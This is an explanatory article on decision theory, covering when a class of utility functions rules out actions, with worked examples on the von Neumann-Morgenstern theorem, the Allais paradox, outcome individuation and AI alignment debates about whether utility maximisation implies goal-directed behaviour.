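# When a class of utility functions constrains behaviour

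## What does it mean for a class of utility functions to constrain behaviour?

In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes an agent prefers. An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Economists, philosophers and artificial intelligence researchers often model an agent as maximising expected utility, which means that it chooses whichever action has the highest utility on average. But if a modeller can choose any utility function and describe the outcomes in as much detail as they like, they can make any behaviour count as optimal. The model is therefore informative only if the modeller restricts the agent's possible utility functions in a way that rules out some behaviour.

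### Outcomes, lotteries and expected utility

An *outcome* is a complete description of whatever the agent may care about, at the level of detail the modeller chooses. For example, *Preferences and Utility*, from the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, includes a taste for gambling in the outcome. For an agent with that taste, winning £10 on a bet and getting £10 as a gift are therefore different outcomes.

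Few actions lead to one outcome for sure. A *lottery* is a probability distribution over outcomes, and each action yields one. The *expected utility* of an action is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(a) = Σ p(o | a) × u(o)

Here the sum runs over all outcomes o, p(o | a) is the probability of o if the agent does a, and u(o) is the utility of o.

An umbrella example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the formula. The chance of rain is 0.6. Getting wet has utility 0, being dry but stuck with an umbrella has utility 5, and being dry with free hands has utility 10. Taking the umbrella gives 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the agent takes it. If the three utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order, but taking the umbrella gives 4 and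 leaving it gives 4.4, so the agent leaves it. When chance is involved, the sizes of the gaps between utilities matter as well as their order.

### What the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem delivers

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived utilities from an agent's preferences between lotteries by imposing four axioms on those preferences, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out. Completeness means that for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if M is at least as good as L, and N is at least as good as M, then N is at least as good as L. Continuity means that if M ranks between L and N, some gamble between L and N is exactly as good as M. Independence means that if M is at least as good as L, then replacing L with M as one prize in a larger lottery, with everything else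 unchanged, never makes the larger lottery worse.

The theorem is that an agent's preferences over lotteries on a finite set of outcomes satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function's expected value ranks the lotteries as the agent does. The function is unique up to multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each, neither of which changes the agent's choices.

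If a traveller maximises expected utility, a single indifference can settle other choices. Suppose the traveller likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, and is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok must have utility 3/4. (If Amsterdam has 1 and Cardiff has 5, Bangkok must have 4, which is the same point on a different scale.) The traveller must then prefer an 80% chance of Cardiff to Bangkok, and Bangkok to a 70% chance of Cardiff, if the alternative in each lottery is Amsterdam.

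But the theorem puts no limit on which outcomes rank high. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* states that "rationality does not impose any conditions on what the utility function looks like", and gives the example of Chris, whose preferences are odd but satisfy the axioms. Chris wants a $30 toy very much and a $20 toy somewhat. With $29, Chris will happily risk $9 to win $1 on a fair coin toss, because winning buys the better toy and losing still leaves enough for the cheaper one. Chris also does not want more than $60, for fear of theft or extortion by a sibling.

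### From one function to a class

An agent can choose one of three lotteries over money. A pays £3 for certain, B gives an even chance of £10 or nothing, and C gives a one-in-ten chance of £80 and otherwise nothing. Their mean payoffs are £3, £5 and £8. If the agent's utility function is u(x) = x, so that each pound adds the same amount of utility, expected utility equals the mean payoff and the agent chooses C. Doubling the utilities and adding seven changes the expected utilities from 3, 5 and 8 to 13, 17 and 23, so the agent still chooses C. If the agent prefers less money, with u(x) = −x, it chooses A, which the axioms also allow.

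A single utility function gives a sharp prediction, but a modeller can seldom settle on one. Most people do not have u(x) = x, since they would rather have a sure million than a coin toss for two million. And a few observed choices are compatible with many functions. In Arbital's *Utility function*, an agent with utility 0 for no ice cream, 5 for vanilla and 8 for chocolate ranks three gambles in the same order as an agent with 8.1 for chocolate. A modeller usually has a *class*, the set of utility functions that the agent might have, given what the modeller knows or is willing to assume. Each function in the class is a *member*.

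The set of actions available in one decision is the *menu*. (Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, use the term "choice problem".) A class *permits* an action on a menu when at least one member gives that action the highest expected utility there, ties included. It *rules out* the action when no member does, so that for every member something else on the menu is better. Write B(u, M) for the best actions on menu M according to the function u. The permitted set for a class U is the union of these over all members:

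P(U, M) = ⋃ B(u, M), with u ranging over U

The three lotteries show how the union behaves. Here are their expected utilities under u(x) = x and under two functions for more cautious agents. Under √x each extra pound adds less utility than the last, and under min(x, 10) money beyond £10 adds no utility.

| Lottery | u(x) = x | u(x) = √x | u(x) = min(x, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: £3 for certain | 3 | 1.73 | 3 |
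| B: even chance of £10 | 5 | 1.58 | 5 |
| C: one chance in ten of £80 | 8 | 0.89 | 1 |

Adding utility functions to a class never removes a lottery from the permitted set. A class containing only x permits only C. If √x is added, the class permits A and C but rules out B. If min(x, 10) is also added, every lottery on the menu is best under at least one function in the class, so the class rules out nothing.

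The class containing only x and √x excludes B, but neither A nor C is enough to exclude it alone. An agent with u(x) = x ranks C highest, while one with u(x) = √x ranks A highest. B becomes permitted if C is removed, since the first agent prefers it to A, and also if A is removed instead, since the second prefers it to C. A class can therefore rule out an action that it would permit in every pairwise comparison. This cannot happen with a single utility function, because an option that is best against each alternative separately is best against all of them together.

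Economists studied this way of collecting winners well before anyone applied it to this question. *Choice and Market Design* (2021) examines choice rules that collect the top option from each of several strict rankings, a construction also known as an Aizerman-Malishevski decomposition. It proves that a choice rule has this form exactly when it is path independent, meaning that splitting a menu into parts, shortlisting from each part, and then choosing from the combined shortlists gives the same options as choosing from the whole menu at once.

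*Justifiable choice* (Heller, 2009) gives a related result for lotteries. Given an axiom about how people respond to favourable and unfavourable trade-offs, there is a unique convex set of utility functions such that an agent chooses an option if and only if it is best for at least one function in the set. "Convex" means that the set contains every weighted average of its members. The pair x and √x is not convex because it leaves out averages such as 0.1x + 0.9√x. This average gives A about 1.86, B about 1.92 and C about 1.61, so B is best. A modeller who allows both x and √x, and has no reason to exclude agents with tastes in between, therefore has to permit B after all.

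### Single actions and patterns of choice

The test so far applies to one menu at a time. A class may permit every action on every menu and still exclude some combinations of actions across menus.

Suppose the outcomes are an apple, a banana and a cherry, and the class contains every utility function on the three fruits. No single choice between two fruits is inconsistent with the class, because some function in it assigns the chosen fruit the higher number. But suppose the agent strictly prefers the apple to the banana, the banana to the cherry, and the cherry to the apple. A utility function that fits all three preferences would need u(apple) > u(banana) > u(cherry) > u(apple), which is impossible because no number is greater than itself. Of the eight possible patterns of strict preference over the three pairs, six correspond to rankings of the fruits. The class rules out the other two,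 which are cycles in opposite directions.

A class of utility functions permits a pattern of choices if and only if a single member makes every action in the pattern best on its own menu. In the money lottery example, the class of x and √x permits choosing B over A and permits choosing B over C, but only x explains the first choice and only √x explains the second, so the class rules out the pair. An agent that could change functions between decisions could make both choices. *Justifiable choice* (Heller, 2012) models agents this way, giving each one several preference relations, called "justifications", and letting the agent use any of them in any choice problem. Whether a pattern counts against a class therefore depends on whether the modeller assumes that the agent's utility function is stable.

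If the utility function is stable, there is an exact test for choices that involve no chance. In the lecture notes *A Representation Theorem for Utility Maximization*, Dean considers a record of everything an agent would be willing to choose from every menu drawn from a finite set. Some utility function fits the record if and only if the record meets two conditions. First, if the agent would choose an option from a menu, it would also choose that option after others are removed. Second, if the agent would choose either of two options from a menu, then after more options are added, it would be willing to choose each of them or neither.

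The fruit cycle fails this test when all three fruits are on the menu. Under the condition on smaller menus, the agent can choose a fruit from the three only if it would also choose that fruit from each pair containing it. But the agent would choose the cherry over the apple, the apple over the banana, and the banana over the cherry, so no choice from the three satisfies the condition. Dean extends the argument to patterns in which some of the comparisons are ties.

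Ties weaken what an observer can conclude. Dean's record lists every option the agent would accept, but a real observer more often sees what Osborne and Rubinstein call a choice function, which gives one option from each menu and doesn't show whether another would have done as well. An agent that cares nothing about fruit could take the apple over the banana, the banana over the cherry and the cherry over the apple on a whim, and a utility function that gives all three the same number fits those choices. The class does exclude a cycle of strict preferences.

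One way to test whether a preference is strict is to see whether the agent will pay to act on it. Suppose an agent with a banana will pay a penny to swap it for an apple, another to swap the apple for a cherry, and a third to swap the cherry for the banana. It can end up with the fruit it started with, three pence poorer. Decision theorists call this a money pump, and many of them use it to argue that rational preferences must be transitive. The argument works only if the agent cares about nothing but the fruits and the money. If an apple taken instead of a banana is a different outcome from an apple taken instead of a cherry, the preferences no longer form a cycle.

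A class of utility functions *constrains* behaviour when it rules out at least one action, or at least one pattern of choices over several menus.

### Where the question comes from

The question in this form comes from "When do utility functions constrain?", a post on the AI Alignment Forum by the user Hoagy. Pace (2019) collected it in *AI Alignment Writing Day 2019*, along with other posts by participants in a summer programme of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who had all of 22 August 2019 to write up ideas they had been thinking about. CFAR (2019), in *MIRI Summer Fellows Program 2019*, describes the programme as a retreat for mathematicians and programmers interested in the technical problem of AI alignment. The post reads like a single day's work, and Hoagy admits at the end that the conclusions are getting shaky.

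If every possible behaviour maximises some utility function, then we can't predict anything about an agent's behaviour from the fact that it maximises utility. The assumption that an advanced agent will be a utility maximiser, which some arguments start from, would then be very weak.

Economists and philosophers had met the same difficulty long before. Amartya Sen complained in *Rational fools* (1977) that if egoism is true by definition, the egoist of economic theory is only someone whose choices are internally consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar objection to expected utility theory, that a suitable redescription of the options can make apparently irrational preferences look rational, which leaves the theory "effectively vacuous" as a standard that an agent might fail to meet. Some decision theorists accept this and treat the theory as a way to organise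 what is known about an agent's beliefs and desires. Others look for further constraints, either on how finely an agent may reasonably distinguish outcomes or on how complicated the preferences attributed to it may be.

Hoagy's proposal is closer to the search for constraints, but it considers the available actions as well as the agent's preferences. A modeller should consider a class of utility functions together with the available actions, because the class can restrict behaviour only if the choice of action affects expected utility under every function in the class.

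## Why does maximising some utility function rule out nothing?

The claim that every behaviour maximises some utility function has a short proof. Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, used it in 2018 against the argument that a highly intelligent system will look like an expected utility maximiser and must therefore pursue goals. Shah replied that a system with no goals also looks like an expected utility maximiser. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* notes that others had made the underlying observation before Shah.

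### A utility function copied from the behaviour

A *history* is everything that has happened to an agent so far, including its own actions. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each history. Take any policy at all, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent collects this amount at every step, and its total utility is the sum. Over ten steps, an agent that always follows the policy collects 10, which is the maximum because no step yields more than 1. An agent that departs from the policy even once collects 9 or less. The policy is therefore the only optimal way to behave. The proof uses no fact about what the policy does, so it works for every policy.

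Shah applies this to a robot that just twitches because a random number generator drives its motors. Suppose the robot can twitch left or right, and its first three twitches are left, left, right. The matching utility function gives 1 for a left twitch at the first step, 1 for a left twitch at the second and 1 for a right twitch at the third. Of the eight possible sequences, only the one that occurred scores 3. Left, left, left scores 2, and right, right, left scores 0. Shah says that if the robot then breaks down, that is also optimal under a utility function that gives 1 for breaking down at exactly that moment.

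(This function fits one run of the random number generator. A function that fits the generator itself, whatever numbers come out, can give 1 to both kinds of twitch, but then every sequence is equally good.)

Nobody could have written down the robot's utility function before seeing the twitches. The function just lists the recorded twitches and assigns 1 to each, so it doesn't predict the fourth. If the robot had twitched differently, we could have written another function that it maximised just as perfectly.

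*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, extends the construction to every object in the universe. Each object perfectly maximises the function that gives 1 to the actual effects of its behaviour and 0 to any other effects. The reply accepts that this doesn't make an object goal-directed. But it argues that if modelling something as an expected utility maximiser is a good idea, its behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to the modeller. Shah's proof is only about when such a model is possible, so it doesn't address this claim about when the model is useful.

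### Episodes that can end early

The construction can fail when an agent's actions affect how long it keeps collecting utility. Suppose an episode lasts at most ten steps, and the robot has a switch that ends it at once. Its policy is to press the switch at the first step and, if it hasn't done so, to twitch left at every later step. Following the policy earns 1. A robot that leaves the switch alone earns 0 at the first step but can then twitch left nine times and earn 9, so disobeying the policy is better under the function that was supposed to make it optimal.

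Someone who had used the same construction in an earlier paper pointed this out to Shah and supplied the fix. The agent should collect 1 only while its whole history matches the policy, so that a single departure brings 0 from that step on. Pressing the switch still earns 1, and leaving it alone now earns nothing. More generally, an agent that first departs from the policy at step t collects t − 1 in total, while an agent that follows the policy collects at least t. If every episode has the same fixed length, the original version already works.

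### What probabilities add

This is consistent with the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, whose axioms do exclude some preferences, but mostly ones that involve chance. In a deterministic world that the agent can predict perfectly, each action leads to one known history, so choosing an action amounts to choosing a history. Continuity and independence are conditions on lotteries, so they impose no constraint here. The axioms then require only that the agent can rank the histories without cycles. An observer can always meet this requirement by ranking the history the agent brings about above all the others.

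Shah explains what the theorem adds by counting how much an observer would have to write down to describe an agent's choices. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs, so a full description of an arbitrary agent needs 45 entries, one for each pair. If the choices are transitive, a ranked list of the ten outcomes is enough. With lotteries, there are infinitely many possible comparisons, but under the theorem ten numbers still determine all of them. Most ways of making these comparisons do not fit any ten numbers.

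Suppose an agent strictly prefers a coin toss between an apple and a banana to having either fruit for certain. No utility function defined only on the two fruits can represent this preference, because the expected utility of the toss is the average of the fruits' utilities, and an average can't be higher than both. But a function can represent it if getting a fruit by chance counts as a different outcome from getting it for certain.

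One critic replied to Shah that the construction works less well once an observer knows the agent's full counterfactual behaviour, meaning what it would do in situations that never arise. It's easy to find a utility function that explains why an agent took an apple instead of a banana, but there may be none that fits how it would choose between every pair of fruits and every pair of gambles on them. A policy in Shah's sense does cover situations that never arise, but each history occurs in it only once, so it can't show how the agent would treat the same outcomes on a second menu.

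Shah agreed that the theory is not empty for an observer with this knowledge, but replied that the argument being criticised doesn't provide it. That argument assumes only that a system is intelligent or coherent, and we can't infer from that what the system would choose between any two particular things. For a particular system, this knowledge is often easy to get. The critic's example was the bacterium *E. coli* searching for food. Once a biologist treats food and energy as the scarce resources, the theory makes predictions about how the bacterium swims, and these could turn out to be false. Shah accepted this too, and also thinks people will probably build AI systems that care about outcomes, but that expectation rests on facts about the builders, not on the axioms.

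### The Allais paradox

The best-known pattern of choice that expected utility theory excludes comes from the French economist Maurice Allais, who published it in 1953. An agent makes two choices. The first is between these lotteries:

- W: 1 million for certain.
- X: an 89% chance of 1 million, a 10% chance of 5 million and a 1% chance of nothing.

The second is between these:

- Y: an 11% chance of 1 million, and otherwise nothing.
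- Z: a 10% chance of 5 million, and otherwise nothing.

In choices of this form, many people strictly prefer the certain prize in the first pair and the larger prize in the second, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. They choose W and Z. To see why no utility function over the amounts of money can fit both preferences, write u(1M) for the utility of 1 million, and so on. The agent strictly prefers W to X if

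u(1M) > 0.89u(1M) + 0.10u(5M) + 0.01u(0).

Subtracting 0.89u(1M) from both sides leaves

0.11u(1M) > 0.10u(5M) + 0.01u(0).

The agent strictly prefers Z to Y if

0.10u(5M) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1M) + 0.89u(0).

Subtracting 0.89u(0) from both sides leaves

0.10u(5M) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1M).

The two results contradict each other. The argument makes no assumption about the agent's tastes: the agent may love money, hate it, or like 1 million better than 5 million. Even the class of all utility functions over the three amounts therefore excludes this pair of strict preferences. (An agent for whom the two sides are exactly equal could choose W and Z without strictly preferring either.)

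If nothing has utility 0 and 5 million has utility 1, both choices depend on whether u(1M) is above or below 10/11 (about 0.909). When u(1M) is 0.95, W has a higher expected utility than X (0.95 against 0.9455), and Y has a higher expected utility than Z (0.1045 against 0.10). When u(1M) is 0.85, X is higher than W (0.8565 against 0.85), and Z is higher than Y (0.10 against 0.0935). An agent that strictly prefers W should therefore take Y, and one that strictly prefers X should take Z.

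The usual preferences violate the independence axiom. Let G be a gamble with a 10/11 chance of 5 million and otherwise nothing. X is an 11% chance of playing G and an 89% chance of 1 million, while Z is an 11% chance of playing G and an 89% chance of nothing. Replacing G with 1 million turns X into W and Z into Y. Both choices therefore come down to whether the agent prefers 1 million or G in the 11% of cases where the two lotteries differ. Independence requires that this preference not depend on what happens in the other 89%.

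Allais did not think that people who choose W and Z are making a mistake. *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) sets out his two reasons. First, it can be sensible to take a large sure gain, however small the risk in the alternative. Second, a 1% chance of nothing matters more when it is the only chance of nothing, as in X, than when it raises an 89% chance of nothing to 90%, as in the second pair. The statistician Leonard Savage's own version of expected utility theory also forbids choosing W and Z, but he violated the theory when he first met Allais's problem. *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden) recounts how he then persuaded himself that he had made an error.

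### One free variable is enough

The contradiction needs u(1M) to be the same number in both choices. Hoagy points out that the paradox pictures a person in an identical state each time, whereas real choices happen at different moments. Suppose the class now contains every function of two things, the amount of money and the time of the choice. If the first choice is at noon and the second at five past, the usual preferences require

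0.11u(1M, noon) > 0.10u(5M, noon) + 0.01u(0, noon)

and

0.10u(5M, 12:05) + 0.01u(0, 12:05) > 0.11u(1M, 12:05).

The two lines have no number in common, so they can't conflict. One function that satisfies both assigns a utility of 0 to getting nothing and 1 to getting 5 million at both times, and assigns getting 1 million a utility of 0.95 at noon and 0.85 at five past. W is then better than X at noon, and Z is better than Y five minutes later. Swapping 0.95 and 0.85 fits the opposite pattern, X and then Y.

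The same trick works for any series of choices between two different lotteries, provided that each choice happens at its own moment. A modeller can set each outcome's utility at that moment to its probability under the chosen lottery minus its probability under the rejected one. The chosen lottery's expected utility then exceeds the other's by the sum of the squares of these differences, which is always positive. When the agent chooses W over X, the utilities are 0.11 for 1 million, −0.10 for 5 million and −0.01 for nothing, so W's expected utility is higher by 0.0121 + 0.01 + 0.0001 = 0.0222. Since the utilities at one moment do not constrain those at the next, the modeller can do this for every choice the agent makes.

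The agent in this model still has a definite utility function and can fail to maximise it. But an observer who knows only that the function belongs to the class can never show that the agent has failed.

Hoagy notes that the paradox also disappears if the sums of money differ slightly between the two choices. The axioms allow a person to assign wildly different utilities to £1, £1.01 and £1.02, so if the second choice offers a million and one pounds, the first choice doesn't constrain it. The theory can fit any behaviour if utility may depend in any way on even one variable that changes from choice to choice.

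### How finely may outcomes differ?

Few people would think that a million at noon and a million at five past differ enough to justify the change in preference, but a modeller needs a reason to treat them as the same outcome. Philosophers were arguing about what that reason could be long before Hoagy's post. They call the question of whether two descriptions pick out the same outcome a question of *individuation*.

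John Broome's example is Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences form a cycle if staying at home counts as a single outcome. Maurice explains that staying at home would make him look like a coward if he could have gone mountaineering, but not if he could have gone to Rome. Treating these as two different outcomes gives four outcomes instead of three. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, writes out the new ranking, which has no cycle: home instead of Rome is best, then Rome, then mountaineering, then home instead of mountaineering.

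Maurice's explanation is plausible, but the same move works on any cycle even without a plausible explanation, as it did on the fruit cycle. Broome calls this the emptiness problem. The psychologist Amos Tversky made the same complaint about the Allais paradox in 1975, writing that without constraints on how to interpret the outcomes "the theory becomes empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints".

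In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome used the problem against a view of rationality named after David Hume. As he puts it, a Humean believes that no preference is irrational on its own, even a preference for the destruction of the world over a scratched finger. A moderate Humean adds that some combinations of preferences, such as cycles, are irrational, which an extreme Humean denies. Broome argues that the moderate position collapses into the extreme one. If people may prefer anything to anything, they may also prefer staying at home instead of going to Rome to staying at home instead of going mountaineering, for any reason or none. Transitivity then excludes no pattern of choices they could actually make.

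Broome offers two ways out. The first is to count outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The second is to allow any distinction but require indifference between outcomes whose difference gives no reason for a preference. For a modeller these have the same effect, because both require outcomes without such a difference to have the same utility. If five minutes give no reason to value a million differently, then u(1M, noon) = u(1M, 12:05). The same holds for the other two amounts, and the Allais contradiction returns. Maurice's case depends on whether a fear of looking cowardly is a good enough reason. If it isn't, he has only three outcomes, and his preferences over them form a cycle. Both remedies treat some preferences as irrational in themselves, which a Humean can't accept.

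James Dreier thinks this is too demanding. He says Maurice may be perfectly rational if he really cares about what he is turning down, but his preferences are irrational if he never noticed the cycle, or noticed it and didn't care. We would have to ask Maurice which is true, because his choices can't settle it. Nobody can offer him a choice between staying at home instead of going to Rome and staying at home instead of mountaineering, since the first is available only when the alternative is Rome and the second only when it is mountaineering. For the same reason, Dreier argues, nobody can reveal intransitive preferences through behaviour alone. The options in any apparent cycle come up at different times and against different alternatives, so an observer can always say that they were not the same options.

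Dreier's test also asks whether Maurice, if he could imagine the choice, would prefer staying at home, having turned down Rome, to mountaineering. Mamou objects that people with good reasons for their choices can fail this test. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice, but her reason is that she gets homesick in Rome if she knows she could have stayed at home. She loves skiing and has no special feelings about turning down a mountain. Her choices seem as reasonable as his, but nothing in her story suggests that she would give the answer the test requires. Mamou concludes that decision theory takes the description of a problem as given and needs a separate theory of which features matter to the agent. If this is right, moderate Humeanism is still tenable, but the modeller has no rule until someone supplies that theory.

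Asking people is even less promising for the Allais choices. The usual redescription is that getting nothing from X comes with regret, because the agent could have had a sure million, while getting nothing from Z does not. Baccelli and Mongin doubt that an ordinary person would recognise this as their own way of dividing up the outcomes. They also think that the debate over individuation misses a larger weakness, which is that nobody who adds the words "with regret" has to say how regret works. So they work it out, using an urn with 100 balls:

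| Lottery | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| X | 5 million | nothing | 1 million |
| Y | 1 million | 1 million | nothing |
| Z | 5 million | nothing | nothing |

On one standard account, an agent's regret is the difference between the utility of the prize it got and that of the best prize it could have got from the same ball. The agent picks the lottery whose largest possible regret is smallest. The largest regret from choosing W is u(5M) − u(1M), which occurs if one of the first ten balls is drawn. The largest regret from choosing X is u(1M) − u(0), which occurs on ball 11. Y has the same largest regret as W, and Z the same as X, because balls 12–100 cause no regret in either choice. An agent that strictly prefers W must therefore also strictly prefer Y, so regret defined this way rules out the pattern it was supposed to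 explain.

Baccelli and Mongin get a different result with disappointment, where the agent compares its prize with the same lottery's average payout. Getting nothing from X is then much worse than getting nothing from Z, because X has the higher average, and a cautious agent can prefer both W and Z. But the value of getting nothing on ball 11 now depends on what the lottery pays on the other balls, which violates the principle that the redescription was meant to protect.

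## What must hold before a class can rule out an action?

Hoagy writes that the agent's actions must "systematically alter the expected utility available to it" under every function in the class. He calls this condition necessary but not sufficient, and doesn't prove either claim. A commenter on the post called the sentence "extremely difficult for me to parse".

Much of the difficulty comes from the word "systematically". Take one member u and one menu M, and call the gap between the best and the worst action the *spread*:

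spread(u, M) = highest EU on M − lowest EU on M

If the spread is zero, the member is *flat* on the menu, meaning every action there is equally good. Hoagy may mean only that no member is flat, so what the agent does matters whichever utility function in the class it has. Or Hoagy may mean that if doing a instead of b raises one member's expected utility, it raises every member's.

Only the weaker meaning fits what the post says about necessity and sufficiency. On a menu of two actions, agreement in direction is sufficient, because the class rules out b if every member strictly prefers a to b. On larger menus, agreement isn't necessary. The functions x and √x rank the three money lotteries in opposite orders, but the class containing only these two still rules out B.

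The words "available to it" also cover later decisions. Turning down a job may do no harm today but prevent a promotion next year. In such cases, the expected utility of an action is the utility the agent can expect if it takes the action and then chooses as well as possible. The definition of spread stays the same with this meaning of expected utility.

### A flat member permits everything

A class can rule out an action on a menu M only if every member has positive spread on M. Suppose some member u is flat on M. Then all the actions tie for the highest expected utility under u, so B(u, M) is the whole menu. The permitted set is the union of B(u, M) over all members, so it is also the whole menu, and the class rules out no action.

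One flat member is enough to remove every prediction, however well the others agree. Suppose a million functions all rank the sure £3 above the other two lotteries, and the modeller adds one for an agent that cares only about tomorrow's weather. The lotteries don't affect the weather, so the new member is flat and the class now permits all three. (The constant utility function is the extreme case, because it is flat on every menu.)

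The size of the spread doesn't matter here, as long as it is above zero, because rescaling the utilities changes the spread but not the agent's choices. An agent that maximises expected utility will act even on a difference of one millionth.

Hoagy uses the condition to explain why maximisation seems so informative in economics textbooks. The utility functions in the exercises vary widely, and include logarithmic and quadratic ones, but under all of them the available actions change the agent's expected utility. This is because textbook writers choose the functions and the actions together to make an interesting problem.

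### In what sense actions and utility are correlated

The post also describes the condition as a question of how far the agent's actions are "correlated" with what can happen. For two actions we can make this exact. Suppose an observer doesn't know which action the agent will take and gives each a probability of 1/2. Let A be 0 for one action and 1 for the other, let U be the resulting utility under one member, and write m₀ and m₁ for the two expected utilities. Then the mean of A × U is m₁/2, the mean of A is 1/2 and the mean of U is (m₀ + m₁)/2, so

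Cov(A, U) = m₁/2 − (m₀ + m₁)/4 = (m₁ − m₀)/4.

The covariance is a quarter of the difference in expected utility. In the umbrella example, taking the umbrella is worth 5 and leaving it is worth 4, so the covariance is 0.25 if taking it is coded as 1. A member is flat exactly when its covariance is zero. The sign of the covariance shows which action is better, so the members agree in direction when all their covariances have the same sign.

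With three or more actions, covariance is unreliable because it depends on how the observer numbers them. Suppose three equally likely actions have expected utilities of 0, 1 and 0. If their codes are 1, 2 and 3, the covariance is zero, although the spread is 1. If the last two codes are swapped, the covariance is 1/3. The relevant property is whether mean utility depends on the action, which the variance of the three expected utilities (2/9 here) measures without any numbering. This variance is zero exactly when the member is flat.

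A utility function can rule out an action only if the agent's choice affects its expected utility, and not just the distribution of its utility. Suppose an agent with u(x) = x can take £5 for certain or a fair coin toss that pays £10 or nothing. The choice completely changes the distribution of its utility, since £5 is certain in one case and impossible in the other. But both actions have an expected utility of 5, so the agent is indifferent and may do either.

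### The denominator example

Hoagy first guessed that a class constrains behaviour when its members are smooth, so that nearly equal amounts of money have nearly equal utilities. The post then gives a deliberately contrived counterexample, an agent that cares only about the denominator of a fraction in its simplest form. This agent is indifferent between 5/9 and 1/9, and prefers either to 3/4.

Suppose the number is the agent's wealth in dollars, which starts at 100. One class contains every utility function that increases with wealth, and another contains every function that increases with the denominator of wealth written as a fraction in lowest terms. Functions in the second class are far from smooth, because gaining one cent raises the denominator from 1 to 100 (100.01 is 10001/100).

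On one menu, the agent can gain 5 or 6 dollars and end with 105 or 106, which both have a denominator of 1. On another, it can multiply its wealth by 1/3 or 1/7 and end with 100/3 or 100/7, which have denominators of 3 and 7.

| Class | Gain $5 or gain $6 | Multiply $100 by 1/3 or by 1/7 |
|---|---|---|
| Utility increases with money | Rules out gaining $5 | Rules out multiplying by 1/7 |
| Utility increases with the denominator | Rules out nothing | Rules out multiplying by 1/3 |

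The denominator class makes a definite prediction on the multiplication menu, opposite to the money class's prediction. But on the menu of whole dollars, every utility function in the denominator class assigns the same utility to all the options, whatever the agent's starting wealth, because adding a whole number to a fraction never changes its denominator.

On the multiplication menu, an agent that starts with $105 instead of $100 ends with $35 or $15, both whole numbers. The denominator class then rules out nothing on this menu either, while the money class still rules out multiplying by 1/7. Whether a class constrains behaviour therefore also depends on the menu and, in this case, on how much money the agent started with.

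### Why positive spread is not enough

Suppose a class contains u(x) = x, for an agent that wants more money, and u(x) = −x, for one that wants less. If the choice is between gaining $5 and gaining $6, each function has a spread of 1. But the first agent takes $6 and the second takes $5, so the class rules out neither action.

This class contains x and −x but not their averages. The equal average is zero everywhere, so it is flat. More generally, if two members rank two actions in opposite ways, some weighted average gives both actions the same expected utility, because the difference in expected utility moves continuously from positive to negative as the weight shifts from one function to the other. So if a class is convex and the menu has only two actions, positive spread for every member is sufficient as well as necessary for the class to rule out an action.

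Once there are three actions, a convex class with no flat member can permit all of them. Suppose the agent values an apple at t, a banana at 1 − t and a cherry at 0.6, and the modeller knows only that t is between 0 and 1. This class is convex, and no member is flat. The gap between the best and worst fruits is smallest at t = 0.5, where the cherry is worth 0.6 and the others 0.5 each. But the agent takes the banana if t is 0.2, the cherry if t is 0.5 and the apple if t is 0.8, so the class rules out none of them.

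### The exact test

The exact test follows directly from the definition. A class U rules out an action b on a menu M if and only if

for every u in U, there is an action a in M such that EU(a) > EU(b) under u.

The action a may differ between members, as it did when the class of x and √x ruled out lottery B. Requiring a single action to beat b for every member would be a much stronger condition.

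The difference shows up if the cherry's value falls from 0.6 to 0.4. At least one of t and 1 − t is always 0.5 or more, so every member prefers either the apple or the banana to the cherry, and the class rules the cherry out. But the apple is worse than the cherry when t is below 0.4, and the banana is worse when t is above 0.6, so neither beats the cherry for every member.

Decision theorists have argued about a very similar case, in which the agent has several probability distributions instead of several utility functions. Expected utility is a sum of probabilities times utilities, so much of the mathematics is the same whichever of the two varies. In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues compare three rules on an example with the same numbers as the fruit example. One bet pays 1 if an event happens, another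 pays 1 if it doesn't, and a third pays 0.4 either way. The agent's probability for the event can be anything from 0.25 to 0.75.

Isaac Levi's rule, E-admissibility, accepts an option if it is best under at least one of the probabilities, so it accepts only the two risky bets. Peter Walley's rule, maximality, rejects an option only if a single alternative is better under every probability, so it accepts all three bets. Γ-maximin chooses the option with the highest minimum expected utility. That minimum is 0.4 for the safe bet and 0.25 for each of the others, so Γ-maximin picks the safe bet, which is the only one E-admissibility rejects.

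A class of utility functions permits exactly the actions that Levi's rule accepts. Whether this is the right rule for a modeller depends on who is uncertain. If the agent has a definite value of t that only the modeller doesn't know, the agent will not take the cherry at 0.4, because for every t another option is better. If the agent itself hasn't settled how much it likes apples and bananas, it might well take the cherry as the safe choice. An argument from sure losses won't settle which rule such an agent should follow, because Schervish and colleagues prove that under all three rules, no finite combination of bets that the agent accepts as favourable can lose for certain.

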